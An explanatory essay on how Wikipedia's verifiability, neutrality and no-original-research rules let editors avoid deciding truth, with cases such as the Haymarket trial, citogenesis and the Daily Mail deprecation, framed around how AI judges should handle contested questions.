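# Wikipedia's verifiability and neutrality rules as substitutes for deciding truth, and whether AI judges should follow them

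## Why does Wikipedia have rules that avoid asking what is true?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger started it, in English, in January 2001. Contributors don't need a doctorate or have to use their real names, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy noted in *Wikipedia Won Our Trust. Can We Use That Model Everywhere?* (2025). Three core content policies govern what goes into an article. They require editors to show that a reliable source has published a claim, but not to find out whether the claim is true. When reliable sources disagree, the article describes the disagreement without taking a side.

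People who build and test AI systems face a related difficulty when they use AI models to judge answers and claims on questions where informed people disagree. The model could give its own answer or, like a Wikipedia article, describe how opinion is divided. Which it should do depends partly on why Wikipedia's editors chose their rules and how well those rules have worked.

Two people who disagree about a point of physics on Wikipedia cannot see each other's qualifications, and there is no editor-in-chief to decide who is right. If both can change the page, they can keep undoing each other's changes, which editors call an edit war. In an early text of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors gave edit wars as the main reason for having a neutrality rule, because an open, international project cannot expect its contributors to agree on what counts as knowledge.

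Such disputes also arise over politics. The Citizens and Technology Lab's *Discovering our Collective Potential with the Science of Wikipedia* (2026) describes a 2023 argument among Ukrainian editors over whether to call Petro Poroshenko, a former president of Ukraine, an "oligarch". One participant, Valentyn, eventually reminded the others that they were trying to write a neutral page from reliable published sources.

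In July 2003, a contributor to a Wikipedia mailing list asked about several doubtful physics articles, including one on "plasma cosmology". In his reply, *Crackpot articles*, Wales (2003) admitted that he knew too little physics to say anything useful about the particular cases, but he proposed a way to sort them. Under his proposal, editors would repair an article on a valid concept, keep an article on a well-known crackpot idea but identify the idea as one that leading scientists reject, and consider deleting an article on an idea that a single anonymous crank had made up. To sort articles this way, an editor has to know how scientists have received an idea, and an editor who knows no physics needs some way to find that out.

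Wales wrote in 2004 that Wikipedia's editors are not equipped to decide whether a novel theory of physics is valid, but they can check whether a reputable journal or publisher has published it. Judging the theory takes years of training, whereas editors need only a library or a search engine to check the journal, and two editors who strongly disagree will still find the same article. The editors rely on the journal's referees to judge whether the theory is any good.

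### The three core policies

Neutrality came first, in 2001. Wales's original statement called for articles that supporters and opponents of an idea could both accept. He suggested that an easy way to do this was to write about what people believe instead of what is so, and added that what people believe is itself a matter of objective fact. An article can report that some people think corporations are criminals, give their reasons, and then give the other side's reply, but it should not argue the point itself. A longer version of the policy turned this advice into a method. It calls a claim a "fact" if nobody seriously disputes it and an "opinion" if it is in serious dispute, regardless of whether it is true. "God exists" is an opinion in this sense, while "Thomas Aquinas believed that God exists" is a fact that a believer and an atheist can both agree to print.

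People with some philosophical training often object that the rule demands the impossible, because nobody can write without a point of view. The policy's drafters replied that they did not claim objectivity and wanted editors to describe disputes without joining them. This assumes that someone can describe a dispute in terms that all the main parties will accept as fair. The drafters treated this as an empirical matter and pointed to the academics, textbook writers and journalists who do it daily. They also cited Wikipedia's own article on abortion, where advocates had traded barbs in early 2001 until editors added a careful account of the competing positions. These examples are reasonable evidence that skilled writers can do this, but weaker evidence that anonymous volunteers can do it on every subject. Wales conceded that some ideologues would accept nothing short of their own view.

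The neutrality rule covered "significant, published" views, but its early text only recommended naming a prominent person who held a view. An editor could therefore assert that a view existed, or that many experts held it, and others had to take this on trust.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, which dates from 2003, requires that readers be able to check that the information in an article comes from a reliable source. Even an editor who is certain of a claim cannot add it until such a source has published it, a principle the policy formerly expressed as "verifiability, not truth". Whoever adds or restores material is responsible for showing that it is verifiable, and does so with an inline citation (a reference placed at the claim itself) to a source that directly supports the claim. Anyone may remove a passage that lacks one. Once an editor has supplied a source in good faith, though, anyone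 who wants the passage removed has to name a specific fault, for instance that the source is unreliable or does not support the sentence. A dispute over whether a claim is true therefore becomes a dispute over whether, say, page 40 of a certain book supports it, which both editors can check.

Citations alone do not stop an editor from arguing a case. Wikipedia's no original research policy, the last of the three and also from 2003, illustrates this with two sentences about the United Nations. Both combine the UN's stated aim of keeping international peace with the number of wars since its creation, 160. Joining the two facts with "but" implies that the UN has failed, while joining them with "and" and putting "only" before the number implies that it has done rather well. Even if both facts have good sources, neither conclusion has one.

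Wikipedia defines original research as any claim for which no reliable published source exists, including any new conclusion an editor reaches by combining sources. If one source supports A and another supports B, an editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only when a reliable source has already made that argument about the same topic. Routine arithmetic, such as working out a person's age, is exempt. A physicist with a correct new theory has to publish it somewhere else first. Wales thought that some people who understood why editors should not build new physical theories from experimental results failed to see why the same rule applied to building new historical theories from documents.

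### How editors settle a dispute

The policies narrow what editors argue about, but editors still have to agree on whether a source is reliable, whether it supports the sentence, and how much of the article a view should get (its "due weight"). They decide these questions by consensus, which under Wikipedia's policy requires neither unanimity nor a majority vote. Most consensus is unspoken, since editors presume that an edit has it until somebody disputes or reverts it.

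When somebody does, the editors move to the article's talk page, a public discussion page, and argue from sources, policy and common sense. The ban on original research does not apply there, so they can analyse and compare sources freely. *I Beg to Differ* (2021), a study of disagreement in online conversations, describes how editors can also tag the article, or a single phrase in it, to mark a dispute over accuracy or neutrality.

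If the talk page fails, the parties can bring in outsiders:

- Where exactly two editors disagree, a third can give a non-binding opinion.
- An editor can post a neutrally worded notice on a noticeboard, a page where people interested in a particular policy or subject look out for questions.
- A volunteer can mediate, though the parties must first show that they have recently discussed the matter at length on the talk page.
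- A request for comment invites the whole community into the discussion. An experienced editor who took no part in it may then close it with a statement of the outcome.

At each of these stages, the quality of an argument, judged by Wikipedia's policies, matters more than the number of people who make it. A minority with better sources can prevail over a majority that merely dislikes a sentence.

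Nobody in this process has the authority to decide the facts. Administrators can block people for edit warring or abuse, and the Arbitration Committee, a panel of editors that handles the hardest cases, can issue binding decisions about conduct. Neither settles disputes about content. If editors can't agree on an article's text, the article usually keeps the version it had before the dispute, though editors often remove contentious material about living people.

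That default matters because many formal discussions end without a decision. In 2018 Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues analysed requests for comment on the English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017; Im's dataset *rfc.sql* (2018) contains 7,316 of them. According to MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, editors had formally closed about 57 percent, and about a third of the total had gone stale, with neither a formal closure nor an obvious agreement. The researchers also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers, and traced the failures to unclear or slanted opening proposals, bickering that made threads too long to digest, and topics too obscure to interest outsiders, among other causes. The encyclopedia can carry on because a stale discussion still leaves a text in place, but that text may survive more because it was there first than because it had the better argument behind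 it.

Sanger, who helped to start Wikipedia and has become a critic of it, argues in *End decision making by consensus* that the meaning of "consensus" has changed. It used to mean an agreed account of the competing views, the "lay of the land", but he says editors now often declare consensus for articles that take one side of a controversy. Two opponents on abortion can agree about what each of them believes without agreeing about abortion, and Sanger says this made it possible to adopt decision by consensus as a policy. If editors have to agree on the answer itself, they again face the problem that the neutrality rule was supposed to remove.

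### AI judges and missing answer keys

An AI judge is an AI model that rates, compares or decides on answers or claims in place of human raters. Developers use these judges mostly to evaluate other AI systems. A judge can rate thousands of chatbot replies as helpful or unhelpful, toxic or harmless, faster than people could and with the same instructions every time.

Developers also need to know whether the judge is any good. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual test. Several people rate each item in a sample, and the evaluators combine those ratings into a single "gold label" per item. The evaluators then treat the gold labels as the correct answers and count how often the judge's ratings match them.

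This is a sensible test when every item has one right answer, as a sum in arithmetic does. It works less well on contested questions, where informed people disagree and no accepted answer key exists. Suppose six out of ten raters find a remark toxic and four do not. If the evaluators label it "toxic" because the majority did, the label records only which group was larger. The test then marks a judge wrong for agreeing with the other four, even if their reading was just as reasonable.

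Guerdan and colleagues write that an item may have no single correct rating because the item or the rating criterion is ambiguous, or because the raters have a principled disagreement. For disputes like those on Wikipedia, it helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. An answer key can then be missing for three reasons: ambiguity, disagreement about facts, or disagreement about values.

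Experts sometimes disagree about facts. Economists, for example, dispute how much a higher minimum wage reduces employment in a given place. The question has a correct answer, and better evidence may one day settle it.

Sometimes people disagree about values. The early neutrality policy's examples of opinions include the view that the United States was wrong to drop atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two people may agree on what happened, including the casualty figures, and still disagree about whether the bombings were wrong, so more research will not necessarily resolve their disagreement.

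Sometimes the question is ambiguous. When asked whether a reply is "helpful", one rater may reward brevity and another thoroughness. Whether a remark is "toxic" can depend on the culture in which someone makes it. In these cases a more precise question may be enough to produce an answer key, because the raters may have been answering different questions.

A single dispute can involve all of these. Whether Poroshenko is an oligarch depends on what the word means, on what he did with his money and influence, and on whether one thinks it fair to use a pejorative term in an encyclopedia.

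Wikipedia's editors and the developers of AI judges thus both need to give some answer to questions that nobody involved has the authority or the means to settle. The editors' solution was to ask instead what reliable sources have published, which strangers can check together.

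## What does "verifiability, not truth" require, and what if the sources are wrong?

A claim needs a reliable published source to enter Wikipedia, but a source does not guarantee inclusion. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as it stood in April 2024, allowed editors to agree to leave out a claim with an excellent source if it did not improve the article. Anyone who wanted to include disputed content had to win the other editors' agreement.

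The policy requires that a reliable source exist for every statement in an article, including those in lists and captions, but the article doesn't always have to cite it. Editors must cite a source for quotations, for contentious statements about people who are living or recently dead, and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" needs no citation unless someone objects.

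An editor who adds a statement must have a source that "directly supports" it, which the policy's notes define as the information being explicitly present in the source. If a biography says only that a chemist left Berlin in March 1933, an editor may cite it for the date, but not for the claim that the chemist was fleeing the Nazis. The source may be expensive, in a foreign language or available only in an archive, as long as somebody could check it.

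Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources. The policy lists some warning signs:

- The claim is surprising or apparently important, but mainstream sources have not covered it.
- Somebody has challenged the claim, and its only support comes from primary sources (such as original documents), self-published sources or sources with a conflict of interest.
- Somebody reports a statement that seems out of character for the person who supposedly made it.
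- The claim contradicts the prevailing view among specialists, especially in science, medicine, history or politics.

An editor has to know something about a field to tell what would surprise the people in it. Editors therefore have to make some judgement of plausibility even here, although it only affects how many sources a claim needs. The policy's notes support this requirement by quoting the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Hume was advising people on what to believe, a question the rest of the policy lets editors avoid.

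### How the phrase left the policy's opening

For years the policy's first paragraph contained the sentence "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". The paragraph went on to explain that the test was whether readers could check that a reliable source had published the material, not whether editors thought it was true, and that verifiability did not guarantee inclusion. The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, a blog post defending the rule, quotes the whole paragraph. In arguments, though, people tended to quote only "verifiability, not truth", without the explanation.

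Editors disagreed about the phrase "verifiability, not truth". *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder* (Skomorokh, 2012), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper in February, described a historian who had lost an argument because of it. One editor commented below the report that Wikipedia is concerned with both verifiability and "veracity", and that the slogan belonged in the dumpster. Another thought that Wikipedia's system had "quite rightly won", and that the historian should first change the consensus among scholars. That same month, Steven Walling of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Wikipedia, said on NPR's *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012) that the case had started a discussion of both the article and the policy's wording.

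After a request for comment in 2012, editors moved the phrase from the opening to a footnote, but the requirement itself hardly changed. The footnote, which was still there in April 2024, describes the phrase as an earlier expression of the principle and refers readers to an essay about it.

### Two readings of the phrase

Some people take "verifiability, not truth" to mean that truth is irrelevant and that editors should repeat what most reliable sources say even when those sources are mistaken. Critics have read it the same way and attacked Wikipedia for it. *The Truth of Wikipedia* (Tkacz, 2012) quotes the journalist Simson Garfinkel, who wrote in 2008 that objective truth "isn't all that important" on the site. John Siracusa, a technology columnist and podcaster, complained that Wikipedia's goal of verifiability kept editors from removing well-sourced claims they could prove false.

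Others read the phrase as a rule about evidence, under which an editor's own belief does not count. The essay "Verifiability, not truth", in a passage that The Wikipedian quotes, compares the policy to a court's rules of evidence. A court that refuses to hear gossip about a defendant still cares whether the defendant is guilty. The Wikipedian also replies to Siracusa, who had said that if truth were the final goal, nobody would ever argue when truth and verifiability conflict. It answers that people argue about what is true all the time, and without sources they would have no agreed place to start.

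The second reading fits the policy better, since even the old opening contrasted what readers can check with what editors "think" is true. The comparison with a court is incomplete. After a court applies its rules of evidence, a judge or jury decides what happened, but nobody on Wikipedia has that job.

Wikipedia's *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by contributors that has no official force, asks editors to take responsibility for whether their sources are right. The essay concedes that the rule makes editors' work easier, because they can leave the question of truth to outside experts. But those experts can be wrong whatever their credentials, so it recommends looking up a source's own sources and searching for opposing opinions before relying on it. This is sensible advice for a careful editor with time to spare. It also brings back the arguments over who is right that the policy was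 meant to prevent, because two editors who investigate the same source may reach different conclusions.

Tkacz argues that Wikipedia's policies still require truth, but about what people believe and what sources say. Editors cannot state as fact that Jesus was resurrected, but they can write that most Christians believe he was, as long as most Christians do. Likewise, an editor who cites a book has to be right about what it contains.

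This works well as long as the article names the source in the sentence. "Smith wrote that the treaty failed" remains true even if Smith was wrong about the treaty. But most sentences on Wikipedia give the claim and put the source in a footnote, so if the source is wrong, the article is wrong too.

### The Haymarket trial

On May 4, 1886, someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up a labour rally near Haymarket Square in Chicago. A jury convicted eight anarchists of conspiracy, and the state hanged four of them. Historians have long regarded the trial as a miscarriage of justice. Timothy Messer-Kruse, a historian at Bowling Green State University, was teaching this account in 2001 when a student asked what everyone had talked about for six weeks if the prosecution had no evidence, and he could not answer.

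Messer-Kruse found in the trial transcript that 118 witnesses had testified, some of them about secret meetings and bomb-making. Chemists had compared a piece of shrapnel from a dead policeman's body with a bomb from an anarchist's home, and reported that the metals were similar. But Wikipedia's article stated that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing".

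In 2009 Messer-Kruse deleted that line. Editors put it back within minutes, he writes in *The “Undue Weight” of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012), although he had cited testimony on the Library of Congress website and one of his own peer-reviewed articles. One editor told him not to replace a majority view with a minority one. When he tried again, he was told that trial documents were not enough and he needed "published books". Another editor explained that if most secondary sources repeated a flawed account, "Wikipedia will echo that". His next attempt was removed within seconds as "possible vandalism".

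He waited until his book on the trial came out in August 2011 and then edited the article again. Another editor reversed the change within five minutes, explaining by analogy that if every historian but one says the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia must report that most historians say it was green and one says it was blue.

Messer-Kruse published his essay in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* on February 12, 2012. He told his university that by the end of the month the "no evidence" line was gone and volunteers had taken up his other suggestions (Bowling Green State University, *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate*, 2012). By October the article gave his interpretation of the trial below those of other historians, according to NPR's *Wikipedia Policies Limit Editing Haymarket Bombing* (2012). The correction took between two and a little over three years from his first attempt, but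 only about two weeks from the essay. His book had already been in print for six months, so the publicity probably prompted the correction. He doubted that everyone had the same ability to lobby Wikipedia from outside.

Some editors disputed parts of his story in the comments on Skomorokh's report. One pointed out that he had made only about a dozen edits in 2009 and another dozen in 2011, and had given up too easily. A second found that he had tried to use a blog as a source. A third had trouble matching his account to Wikipedia's edit history. These objections bear on how patient and courteous each side was, but they do not justify the sentence he wanted to remove.

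Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of Wikipedia, gave the best defence of the editors when he appeared with Messer-Kruse on NPR in February 2012. Lih called the book solid scholarship but said that other historians had not had time to absorb it. He was not sure that anyone would want volunteers, who are not experts, to interpret trial records themselves, though he admitted that this leaves Wikipedia "trailing-edge" on recent historical research. Messer-Kruse replied that he had been publishing on the subject since 2003, and that academic encyclopedias had commissioned articles from him that used his research. An editor who can recognise an expert can sometimes adopt new research sooner than one who has to wait for most historians to accept it.

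Lih's defence is convincing on whether the trial was fair. Messer-Kruse's view was unusual, and he conceded to NPR that the prosecutors had not accused the defendants of throwing the bomb and that the trial took place amid public hysteria. A volunteer working from a transcript is in no position to overrule the historians who have studied the trial and its circumstances.

The sentence in the article made a different claim, however. When the governor of Illinois pardoned the surviving defendants in 1893, he wrote that the evidence did not connect them with the bomb-thrower, which is an assessment of the evidence. "The prosecution did not offer evidence" describes what happened in court, and anyone who reads the transcript can see that it is false. The verifiability policy allows primary sources in some cases, and this seems a good case for using one.

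The rule slowed the correction, but the editors also applied it more strictly than it required. By their own analogy, if even one historian says that the sky was blue, the article must mention it. Walling similarly said on NPR that when sources seriously disagree, Wikipedia should describe the debate instead of trying to decide what is true. One editor who commented on Skomorokh's report thought the article was long enough to have had room for Messer-Kruse's findings.

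### When the sources copied Wikipedia

More than a century of books contradicted Messer-Kruse. In other cases, an error starts on Wikipedia, and a newspaper that copies it then becomes the source for it. Editors call this circular reporting, or "citogenesis".

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that it was also called a "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke and gave no source. According to a *New Yorker* account quoted in *The Invention Of The Brazilian Aardvark* (Walsh, 2014), Breves searched for the phrase about a year later and found it on hundreds of other websites. It later appeared in the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. Editors removed the name only after the *New Yorker* article came out in May 2014, almost six years after the edit (*Brazilian aardvark*).

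Breves's addition broke the rule from the start, because no reliable source supported it. Anyone could have deleted it that afternoon, but the policy relies on somebody noticing. Once newspapers had printed the name, an editor who wanted to keep it could cite them, and the claim then appeared to meet the rule.

To prevent this, the policy prohibits citing Wikipedia itself or publications that rely on it. But a newspaper seldom reveals where it found a nickname. Wikipedia's *Template:Circular reporting*, a warning label for suspicious citations, instructs editors to use a search tool to find when the claim first appeared in the article, and then look for a reliable source from before that date. If there is none, the later sources may have copied Wikipedia.

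This check requires no knowledge of zoology, and two editors who disagree about coatis can both do it. It also works for claims that aren't about nicknames. In 2014 an anonymous editor added a claim to the article on the comedian Dave Gorman that he had taken a career break for a sponsored hitchhike around the Pacific. When someone questioned the claim, an editor cited an article in a regional newspaper, *The Northern Echo*, as evidence. *Circular reporting* notes that the newspaper published its article after the claim appeared on Wikipedia.

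Removing an error is easier than replacing it with the right answer. Casio introduced its F-91W digital watch in 1989, the year given in IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame*. Wikipedia's article gave the year as 1991, and the BBC repeated this in 2011. According to *Circular reporting*, inquiries to primary sources repeatedly confirmed 1989, but the BBC's reputation made the wrong date hard to remove. A private reply to an inquiry is not a published source, so it could not outweigh a BBC article.

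In 2019 the television station KSNV reported on the mistake as an example of citogenesis. Editors then restored the 1989 date, citing KSNV's report, eight years after the BBC article. They could have corrected it much earlier with an old catalogue or magazine, if anyone had found one. Instead, they needed a journalist to publish a story about Wikipedia's error, as they had needed the *New Yorker* for the coati article.

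### When scholars repeat each other

Checking dates does not help with an error older than Wikipedia. Many people have heard that spinach got its reputation for iron from a misplaced decimal point that made its iron content look ten times too high. *Academic urban legends*, a 2014 paper by the anthropologist Ole Bjørn Rekdal in *Social Studies of Science*, investigates this story. Lusk's *Popeye was wrong. Or was he right?* quotes Rekdal's opening example, a 1995 article in the *Journal of Internal Medicine* in which K. Sune Larsson told the story and cited a 1981 article by Hamblin.

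Rekdal then looked up Hamblin and found no evidence for the decimal error, as his paper on *academic urban legends about spinach and iron* describes. Hamblin gave no reference for it and did not say who had made it, when, or who had discovered it. Many other authors had nevertheless repeated the story in journals and books.

No one challenged the story in detail until September 2010, 29 years after Hamblin's article, when Mike Sutton published his investigation in The Dysology Hypothesis' *The Discovery of Braced Myths*. Sutton suggested that the high figures had other causes, such as contamination during the analysis or confusion between fresh and dried spinach. *The wrong old narrative* later reported a real decimal error, about dried peas and beans, in a 1939 article in *Science*. In the 1970s, the nutrition researcher Arnold Bender may have misremembered it as an error about spinach and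 so started the legend.

If an editor had added the decimal-point story to Wikipedia in 2005 and cited Larsson, the addition would have fully met the verifiability rule. The source was a medical journal, it stated the claim explicitly, and the editor would have added no inference. A more diligent editor might have followed Larsson's reference to Hamblin and found the same claim there. The policy now cites Rekdal's paper in a note on using original sources directly. That is good practice, but an editor who did so here would still have had to notice that Hamblin offered no evidence.

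Asking for several sources would not have helped much either, because the sources were not independent. Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024), in *Scientific telephone*, traced an estimate of how much of the Earth lichens cover to a 1987 publication that was not peer reviewed and gave no evidence for the figure. They found the estimate 37 times in popular media and in 76 academic articles, which other works had cited 4,125 times in total. Some authors gave no source, and some changed the number or its context. An editor who needed several good sources for the estimate could have found dozens that all went back to the same unsupported figure.

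Publishing a correction may not change the balance of sources for a long time. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, examined 613 articles that cited one of three papers exposing a scientific myth. Of these, 468 affirmed the myth the paper had criticised, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Three myths are a small sample, and Letrud and Hernes chose cases where the misconception was already widespread. For such myths, though, an editor who counts articles will keep finding a majority for the error well after somebody has disproved it.

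### May editors leave out what they know to be false?

*Verifiable but not false*, another unofficial Wikipedia essay, argues that editors are not justified in repeating a claim they know is false, even if five reliable sources repeat it. They can leave it out, because the verifiability policy does not guarantee a place for verifiable material and requires whoever wants it included to win agreement.

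The defence distinguishes adding a claim from omitting one. An editor's private knowledge can never justify adding a claim to an article, but it can be a reason to leave one out. Omitting whether the prosecution offered evidence at the Haymarket trial, or when a watch was released, makes an article less informative but does not mislead readers on that point.

What editors can do about a false claim depends largely on how they know it is false. The essay's main example is breaking news, where several newspapers may print an early version of events and correct it later. Editors then only need to prefer the later reports, which still means comparing published sources. They can spot a circular citation by comparing dates, and check the "no evidence" line by opening the transcript. Strangers who don't trust each other's expertise can agree on the answer in all of these cases.

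In other cases they cannot. The essay says that avoiding known falsehoods "often requires expertise", and suggests that editors consult experts about questionable ideas. But when editors leave out a well-sourced claim because a chemist among them says it is wrong, they have to judge whether the chemist is right. A crank who is certain that the physics textbooks are mistaken can make the same request. The rule against relying on an editor's belief exists because other editors often can't tell the chemist from the crank.

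Omission can also distort an article. An editor who removes a well-sourced finding as "known to be false" may be correcting an error or getting rid of inconvenient evidence. Requiring editors to agree gives some protection, since one person's certainty is not enough, but it also means that their collective opinion decides whether the claim is treated as false. In 2009 Messer-Kruse knew that the "no evidence" line was wrong, but his knowledge had no effect until other editors came to share it.

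Even where the defence works, it only lets editors leave a claim out. An editor who read Hamblin's article in 2005 and noticed the missing evidence could have explained this on the talk page and persuaded the others to drop the decimal-point story. But editors still could not have written in the Wikipedia article that the story was a myth until a reliable source had published that conclusion.

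## Who decides which sources are reliable, and is that a judgement of truth?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which sources are reliable. The Wikimedia Foundation leaves these decisions to them, and no outside body approves the results. If editors agree that a newspaper is unreliable, they can remove every claim from it that has no other source.

### What editors look for

When editors discuss a "source", they may mean a book or article, its author, the journal or newspaper that carried it, or the publisher. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, all of these can affect reliability. The best sources come from organisations that have professionals check facts, legal issues and arguments. Editors therefore usually prefer a peer-reviewed journal to a newspaper, and a newspaper to a personal website. They may still accept a personal website if independent publishers have published its author's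 work in the same field.

Editors also ask whether a source is independent of its subject, since a company benefits from praising its own products. They consider the source's reputation for accuracy and treat published corrections as a good sign. The source has to suit the claim. A newspaper may be a good source for an election result but not for a medical claim, and an opinion column shows what its author thinks but rarely establishes a fact.

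A source doesn't have to be neutral to be reliable. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, give the example of a government source that presents only the official view. It may be biased, but it is probably very reliable about what the government's position is.

Most of these criteria concern how a publisher works, so an editor can apply them without having an opinion on the disputed claim. An exception is made for publications whose views other sources widely consider extremist. To apply it, editors have to look at the views themselves, and they must already have decided which other sources to listen to.

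### The noticeboard and the graded list

Wikipedia editors who disagree about a source can take it to the reliable sources noticeboard, where they discuss whether it is reliable for a particular statement. The same publications kept coming up, so in 2018 editors started collecting the outcomes in a list of "perennial sources". The list is an information page, not a policy. It covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly, and sorts them into five grades.

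| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | The source has a reputation for checking facts | *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Guardian* |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or it depends on the case | *National Review*, *Salon* |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally not use it, and never for claims about a living person | *The Federalist*, *Daily Kos* |
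| Deprecated | Editors should not cite it, except for uncontroversial facts about itself | *Daily Mail*, Occupy Democrats, RT |
| Blacklisted | It is on Wikipedia's spam blacklist, usually because people kept inserting links to it | Natural News, The Points Guy |

Many grades apply to only some of a source's articles. Johnson and colleagues report that editors consider *Forbes* generally reliable when a staff member wrote the article but not when an outside "contributor" did. Editors also trust the technology site CNET for articles from before October 2020, and HuffPost on subjects other than politics.

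The list contained 356 web domains in September 2021, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), and 880 by the time of *What did Elon change?* (2025). That is still a tiny fraction of the more than 1.5 million different domains cited in the English edition as of May 2020, according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (Yang and Colavizza, 2022). *What did Elon change?* found that 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's citations went to generally reliable sources, 2.9 percent to generally unreliable ones and 0.04 percent to blacklisted ones. Most citations therefore go to sources without a formal grade, which individual editors judge for themselves.

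Editors of other language editions decide for themselves which sources are reliable. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (2023) found source reliability lists in 12 editions. Editors were actively maintaining six of them. The Persian list had only 14 sources.

### The Daily Mail decision

The *Daily Mail* is a British tabloid with one of the most widely read news websites in the world. Wikipedia's editors had argued about it since at least early 2015. In January 2017 an editor called Hillbillyholiday opened a request for comment on whether to "prohibit the use of the Daily Mail as a source". Mayhew (2017), in *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail as ‘cynical politically motivated attempt’*, reports that 58 of the 84 editors who took part (69 percent) were in favour.

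Supporters of the ban pointed to the *Mail*'s record. According to The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, one editor accused the newspaper of making up quotes and doctoring pictures, and linked to several examples. The editor also argued that Wikipedia would lose nothing by excluding the *Mail*, because other newspapers would have reported anything that really happened. Opponents replied that a blanket ban on a mass-circulation newspaper was unjustified because the paper would sometimes be a suitable source.

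After about a month, the discussion closed with a finding that the *Mail* was "generally unreliable" and that editors should generally not cite it. The closing statement cited the paper's reputation for "poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Journalists called this a ban, though Nieman Lab described it as more like an agreement among Wikipedia's most active editors, since anybody can edit an article. The statement also included requests for a software filter to warn people who tried to cite the *Mail*, and for volunteers to review the existing citations, which Crikey put at about 12,000 links.

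The *Mail* became the first "deprecated" source, and editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018. They have since deprecated many others by the same method. The main purpose, according to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, is to avoid endless discussion of the same issues. Johnson and colleagues report that once editors have judged a source unreliable, the median time its citations stay in articles falls by a factor of three.

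The *Mail* called the decision politically motivated. It noted that the paper and its website had published more than half a million stories in the previous year, yet the press regulator had upheld only two inaccuracy complaints against each. *The Times* also suspected that Wikipedia's editors disliked the *Mail*'s opinions more than they cared about accuracy.

Neither side's figures show how often the *Mail* was wrong. A paper that publishes half a million stories a year will produce plenty of bad examples even if it is fairly careful, and a list of them doesn't show whether it does worse than its competitors. The *Mail* counted only errors for which the regulator had upheld a complaint. But invented quotes are stronger evidence than ordinary mistakes, because they suggest that a paper's checks have failed or that it doesn't want them to work.

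More recent decisions have used other kinds of evidence. In 2025 editors held a request for comment on Science-Based Medicine, a website that criticises unproven treatments. A copy of the perennial sources list from June 2025 describes the site as generally reliable because it has a credible editorial board, publishes its editorial guidelines, and is cited by other reliable sources. The label beside this summary read "no consensus", which could have misled an editor in a hurry. In February 2026 editors blacklisted archive.today, which stores copies of web pages, after the site altered some of its copies. They began removing about 695,000 links to it.

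### The argument that editors judge truth at one remove

Editors adopted the verifiability rule so that they would not have to decide what is true. An objector can argue that choosing sources brings the same decision back:

1. Editors do not judge whether a claim is true. They judge whether the source that published it is reliable on that subject.
2. A source is reliable on a subject if most of what it publishes on that subject is true.
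3. To judge a source reliable, editors therefore have to judge that most of its claims on the subject are true.
4. So editors do judge truth, at one remove from the claim in dispute.

Editors care about a source's reputation for accuracy because they think the source deserves it. If they learned that a respected newspaper had invented half its stories, they would stop citing it, even if many people still admired it. So the policy's reference to *reputation* is not a good reason to reject the second premise.

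However, this argument shows only that somebody has to find out how often a source is right, such as whether 95 percent or 60 percent of a newspaper's factual reports are true. An editor can believe that 95 percent of them are true without having investigated a particular report, just as a person can know that a thermometer is accurate without already knowing today's temperature. If the editor knows nothing else about that report, it makes sense to consider it 95 percent likely to be true.

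Philosophers discuss this problem under the name of testimony, meaning what people learn from being told. David Hume, whom the verifiability policy quotes on proportioning belief to evidence, thought that people are justified in trusting witnesses only because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. If he was right, editors who rely on a newspaper's reputation are trusting that somebody has compared its reports with the facts. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid thought that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt. His view is closer to how editors treat the many sources that nobody has questioned, but it is less helpful at the noticeboard, where discussions start because somebody has a doubt.

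In *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (MIT Technology Review, 2008), Simson Garfinkel similarly complained that verifiability is an appeal to the authority of other publications, many of which check nothing or only ask the subject of an article whether it is correct. His example was the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose Wikipedia article described him as a film director although he had made only one short experimental film. Other editors kept reversing Lanier's corrections, and accepted the change only after the website Edge published his essay complaining about the error.

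The evidence was Lanier's word both times. Edge could presumably confirm that the claim came from Lanier, whereas Wikipedia's editors could not tell whether he was the person changing the article. It is hard to see what else Edge contributed. Garfinkel worried that editors defer to publishers without knowing how careful those publishers are. The perennial sources list, which editors started ten years later, partly addresses this concern by recording what they have found out about each publisher. But it also makes the objection above more pressing, because editors now openly judge the publishers.

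Tkacz thinks that Wikipedia still requires truth about what sources say. He disagrees with Wales's view that the neutrality rule lets people sidestep philosophical debates. In Wales's example, someone who believes truth is socially constructed can work with someone who believes it corresponds to reality. Tkacz replies that they can work together only because Wikipedia has its own procedures for establishing certain truths, such as whether a text counts as published, whether it is reliable and whether it supports a sentence. He expects the usual quarrels about truth to return as quarrels about these questions.

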